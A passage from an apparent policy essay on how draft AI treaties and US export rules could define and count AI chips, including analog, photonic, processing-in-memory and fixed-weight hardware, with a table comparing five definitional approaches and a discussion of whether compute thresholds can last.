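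The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, plus hardware that owners could repurpose for it, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. It doesn't require a digital processing unit, so an analog or photonic chip could qualify. But the draft also makes AI chips a subset of "advanced computer chips", which means chips made with a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. Peking University's 40-nanometre equation solver would therefore not be an AI chip, however fast it was. The commentary on the same article is broader and calls for monitoring any chips above the limit that owners could configure to train or run AI.

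Converting an analog chip to H100-equivalents requires a bit length, as the US rule does. The draft handles training totals better, by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If an 8-bit operation is equivalent to half a 16-bit one, the actual number is higher for anything below 16 bits, so nobody has to determine the precision of a noisy crossbar.

The memory limit makes a large difference to processing-in-memory (PIM). The decode device in the section on memory chips holds 70 gigabytes and has a TPP of 112. Under MIRI's draft, the nineteenth connected device would put the group over the memory limit. A sister draft, *Article II* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses almost the same unit but has no memory limit, so an owner could connect more than 2,200 of these devices without monitoring.

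Eighteen of them would together have 1,260 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold the weights of the top open models, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts at about a terabyte. Their combined TPP would be about 2,000, less than 1% of the limit. MIRI's draft deliberately permits people to run existing models, and its memory limit is meant to prevent distributed training. But Barnett expects governments would have to monitor even small clusters if a model were dangerous to run at all.

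Other proposals largely leave open which hardware they would cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defers to the US export criteria and notes that officials have already had to update them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists "What constitutes an AI-relevant chip?" among the questions an international body would have to answer. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing.

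### Five approaches applied to four chips

A drafter who wants to cover unfamiliar hardware could name it in the text, add memory to the criteria, test chips on a fixed model, use physical proxies, or let a technical body decide. The table applies each approach to IBM's 64-core chip, Lightmatter's photonic processor, SK hynix's AiM memory chip and Taalas's HC1. The scores in the first row use the multiplier of 8 from the 2022 US rule but omit its condition on transfer speed.

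| Approach | IBM (analog crossbar) | Lightmatter (photonic) | AiM (PIM) | HC1 (fixed weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the units | Works: about 505 | Works, once it is clear how the maker counts: 524 or 1,048 | No effect: 16 | No effect: 2,176 or more at 8 bits |
| Add memory bandwidth and capacity | Fails: no DRAM traffic for weights, and room for only 4.2 million | Fails: measures the attached memory, not the optics | Works if internal bandwidth counts: 1 GB at 1 TB/s | Fails if only DRAM counts |
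| Test on a fixed model | No score on a large model | No score on a large model yet | Works for a group of chips with a host | Works only if the test uses its one model |
| Power, transistors or area | Fails: power and transistor count are low for its speed, though its area is high | Transistor count works: 50 billion | Fails: looks like ordinary memory | Transistor count works: 53 billion |
| Technical body | Works after a decision | Works after a decision | Works after a decision | Works after a decision, which could depend on the model |

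### Naming the units

A clause that names analog and photonic units has to specify how to count their operations. The 2022 formula gave odd results, but there is a simpler one. Each time a converter reads a wire or a detector, the reading is a finished sum of products, so:

operations per second = 2 × weights in each sum × finished sums per second

In its fast mode, IBM's chip computes 16,384 sums, each over 256 weights, every 133 nanoseconds. The formula gives 63 TOPS, which matches IBM's figure. In the accurate mode, each sum takes four passes, so the formula gives 16 TOPS, which also matches IBM's figure.

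The definition needs one more condition for diffractive chips, because their designers count every path of light as a multiplication. The condition could be that only weights a designer can set independently are counted. For the 160,000-point layer used earlier to explain Tsinghua's ACCEL chip, this lowers the calculated speed from about 4,600 TOPS to 4.4.

The formula also gives engineers a quantity to meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews proposals for chips that record their own operations and notes that the H100 already has performance counters that could be adapted. A crossbar runs no instructions, but a meter could count its converter readings. No such meter is ready for use in a treaty, even for digital chips.

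Naming analog units in a law would not change the operation counts for AiM or the HC1, because both are already digital. AiM's count is low but correct, and the HC1's maker doesn't publish one.

### What broad wording catches

Replacing the list with a definition that covers any circuit that multiplies quickly could also bring in ordinary processors (CPUs). CSET examined how a rule written for AI chips applied to CPUs. After checking more than 900 chip products, its analysts found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors might need an expedited one.

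Even digital operations are harder to count on such chips. CPU makers rarely publish TOPS, so an exporter multiplies the number of operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a 64-core chip performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle. Its TPP is about 2,100 at a base speed of 2 GHz and 3,150 at a boost speed of 3 GHz. If the chip covers 1,000 square millimetres, only the TPP at boost speed puts it in the lower US tier. When CSET wrote, US officials hadn't specified which speed to use.

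A definition that covers CPUs would also hurt companies that nobody meant to regulate, such as Intel, which got 27% of its revenue from China in 2023. CSET expects that American designers would disable the matrix circuits in chips for China, and that Chinese buyers might switch to domestic processors anyway. But if CPUs were exempt, Chinese companies could run models on them and free their scarce AI chips for training.

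### Adding memory

Memory criteria are the natural way to cover PIM, but the usual ones measure traffic between a chip and its DRAM. The January 2026 US policy uses this measure, so on a literal reading it doesn't count bandwidth inside a memory chip. It would also miss the HC1, which stores its weights in its wiring.

A drafter could avoid the word DRAM by asking how many bytes of weights a chip holds and how often it can use all of them once. The product is comparable to memory bandwidth:

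- **H200:** 141 gigabytes, 34 times a second, or 4.8 terabytes per second
- **AiM:** 1 gigabyte, about 1,000 times a second, or 1 terabyte per second
- **HC1:** 3 to 6 gigabytes, 17,000 times a second, or 50 to 100 terabytes per second
- **IBM's chip:** about 2 megabytes at 4 bits per weight, 7.5 million times a second, or 16 terabytes per second

This rule rates the HC1 sensibly for single-user decode, but it also puts IBM's chip, which is too small to hold a useful language model, ahead of the H200. The rule therefore needs a minimum capacity, which should apply to a whole group of connected chips so that an owner can't avoid the rule by splitting a model across many small ones. Lightmatter's processor would still have no rating of its own, because the optics hold only 65,536 weights and the rest come from whatever memory the owner attaches.

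Capacity limits can also cover ordinary computers. MIRI's draft counts "accelerator memory" without defining it. If a Xeon with matrix circuits is an accelerator, a single database server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory exceeds the 1,280-gigabyte limit. Scher and colleagues justify a speed-based unit by arguing that memory and other features matter less for AI training than operations per second, which is reasonable for training but wrong for decode.

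### Testing chips on a fixed model

Regulators could directly measure how many tokens per second a chip produces with a chosen model, provided the answers are accurate enough. This would work with any technology. The accuracy requirement would also ensure that tests use a mode that gives good enough answers, which matters because IBM advertises 63 TOPS but ran its accuracy tests at 16.

The result would depend heavily on the test. On a model with 70 billion weights, the example PIM device is faster than an H200 when serving one user but more than 30 times slower when serving 50. The test needs to cover several batch sizes and prompt lengths, and the law has to specify which results matter.

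The HC1 is an extreme case because it would score about 17,000 tokens per second if the regulator chose Llama 3.1 8B and zero if it chose any other model. Letting each fixed-weight chip run its own model would avoid the zero, but the scores would no longer be comparable. IBM's and Lightmatter's hardware would get no score on a 70-billion-weight model today. That result fairly describes what one chip can do, but a regulator could learn little from it about a larger version planned for next year.

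Companies tune hardware and software for benchmarks, and a legal limit would give them a reason to tune for a low score. They could ship a chip with slow software and release faster software after the test, so the regulator would need to know whether a chip's performance limit is permanent. CSET describes how Intel disabled a vector feature in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (low-level software) and later by physically fusing it off. A benchmark might give the same result in both cases, but only the second change is hard to reverse.

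### Power, transistors and area

Inspectors can measure physical quantities without understanding how a chip calculates. Power is especially convenient because data centres already meter it. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and other scientific work can draw as much, and Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors monitoring power would mistake such work for AI training.

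Power is also a poor measure for chips designed to use less of it. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full power. The same power would run around 1,700 of IBM's chips in fast mode, with a combined TPP of about 870,000, three and a half times MIRI's limit. The error is reversed for Lightmatter's processor, because 11 kilowatts would run only about 140 of them, with a combined TPP of roughly 60% of the limit if a MAC counts as two operations.

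The US foundry presumption uses a transistor count, and both Lightmatter's processor and the HC1 exceed a 30-billion ceiling. IBM's memory cells contain only about 34 million transistors. A transistor count can't distinguish AiM from plain DRAM of the same capacity, because almost all of AiM's transistors are in its memory cells. If the count included memory chips, even an ordinary 32-gigabit DRAM die would exceed the ceiling, because it has one transistor per bit and therefore more than 34 billion.

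The computing performance of a given chip area depends on the manufacturing process and the design. An H100 has about 19 TPP per square millimetre, while IBM's chip has about 3.5. A limit on total wafer area that allowed useful analog research would therefore allow far more digital computing. MIRI's 28-nanometre cut-off is another physical proxy. It makes sense for GPUs, which need advanced transistors, but not for analog arrays or stacked DRAM, which can reach useful speeds with older ones.

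Scher and colleagues also rely on appearance in MIRI's plan for monitoring factories. They expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix circuits. Neither the HC1 nor IBM's chip has high-bandwidth memory.

### Letting a technical body decide

A technical body could examine and rate each new design. For a fixed-weight chip, the rating could even account for which model the chip contains, which no general formula can do.

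MIRI's draft creates a body whose director can propose changes to technical definitions. In an emergency, the director can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. This emergency power doesn't cover the definition of an AI chip or the conversion formula. If a new photonic chip suddenly became important, the director could lower the cluster limit for everyone but couldn't immediately change how photonic operations count.

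The United States and China could each veto a change. China is developing photonic chips as an alternative to restricted American ones, so it might well object to a rule that counts them. A veto would be less likely before either country had an industry to protect.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency that could lower the computation limit if algorithms improved. This would help account for better algorithms but wouldn't settle how to count an analog chip's operations towards the limit.

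MIRI's draft also deals with new hardware by restricting research on faster or more efficient AI chips, because they use less electricity for the same work and are easier to hide. The restriction would probably cover much of the research on analog, photonic and in-memory chips. This would reduce the need for a perfect definition, but it would also stop work that could make harmless AI cheaper to run.

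### Whether compute thresholds can last

All these repairs make sense only if counting operations is worth preserving. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In a passage Ansari quotes, she called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler see the operation count as a first filter and agree that it is not sufficient by itself. They argue that a regulator can use both compute thresholds and capability thresholds rather than choosing between them. They also want more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms.

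Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to match a model that took 10^25. The new run's effective compute would still be 10^25 operations. The weakness of this measure is that the adjustment can vary widely. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which over two years give factors of 9 and 3,600.

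Thresholds can also come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 of them 10^26. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's work but miss more of the efficient models that worry Hooker. Both problems can get worse at the same time, because developers are spending more on training while each operation achieves more.

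Later critics focus on inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could match one above it if its operator uses enough computing on each answer. But an operator who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference computing might not be able to use most of it well. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model, which its developer can't know in advance. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that better algorithms would erode a threshold for inference as they erode one for training.

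*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues, less flatteringly, that thresholds survive because officials can inspect and license chips, which suits existing export controls. That is partly true, but a measure that officials can enforce has value. A better measure of risk would be of little use in a treaty between rivals if nobody could check it.

A law can count the work of an analog chip by explicitly including it in the definition, because the chip performs the same mathematics as a digital one. Algorithmic progress is harder to address because a better algorithm reduces the number of operations, and no wording can restore the old link between the count and the model's abilities. It is also much more urgent, since it already affects every model, while analog training is nowhere near any legal threshold.

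### Writing the clause now or waiting

The best reason to wait before writing a rule for this hardware is that it is far from frontier use. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers brain-inspired chips and IBM's analog work, considers it unlikely that operators will soon install such chips beside Nvidia GPUs at rack scale. The hardware and software aren't ready, and the chips can't handle large batches. Regulators who write a rule now could also choose the wrong convention, as US officials arguably did with the 2022 formula that they dropped a year later.

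Barnett, writing about AI governance in general rather than analog chips, argues for acting early. Nobody knows in advance when it will become too late to restrain AI development, so governments should keep their options open while that is still easy. Hardware is also slow to change. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Engineers would need to know what counts as an operation before they could build the meters.

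For analog and photonic chips, the case for writing the clause now seems stronger. Removing "digital" from the US text and adding a simple counting rule would put little or no existing hardware under control. Of the two affected chips in the table, only Lightmatter's processor could reach a US tier, and only at 16 bits using the higher of its two possible counts. Neurophos's planned chip would be far over the main limit, but the company would know the rule before it had customers. If the counting rule proved wrong, officials could correct it before it affected much trade.

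Waiting makes more sense for a general memory limit. PIM devices with high bandwidth and low operation counts could already be useful, but a careless limit would also catch useful servers and gaming cards. Officials could start by requiring makers to report internal bandwidth and weight capacity, so that they know how high these figures run in ordinary products before they set a limit.
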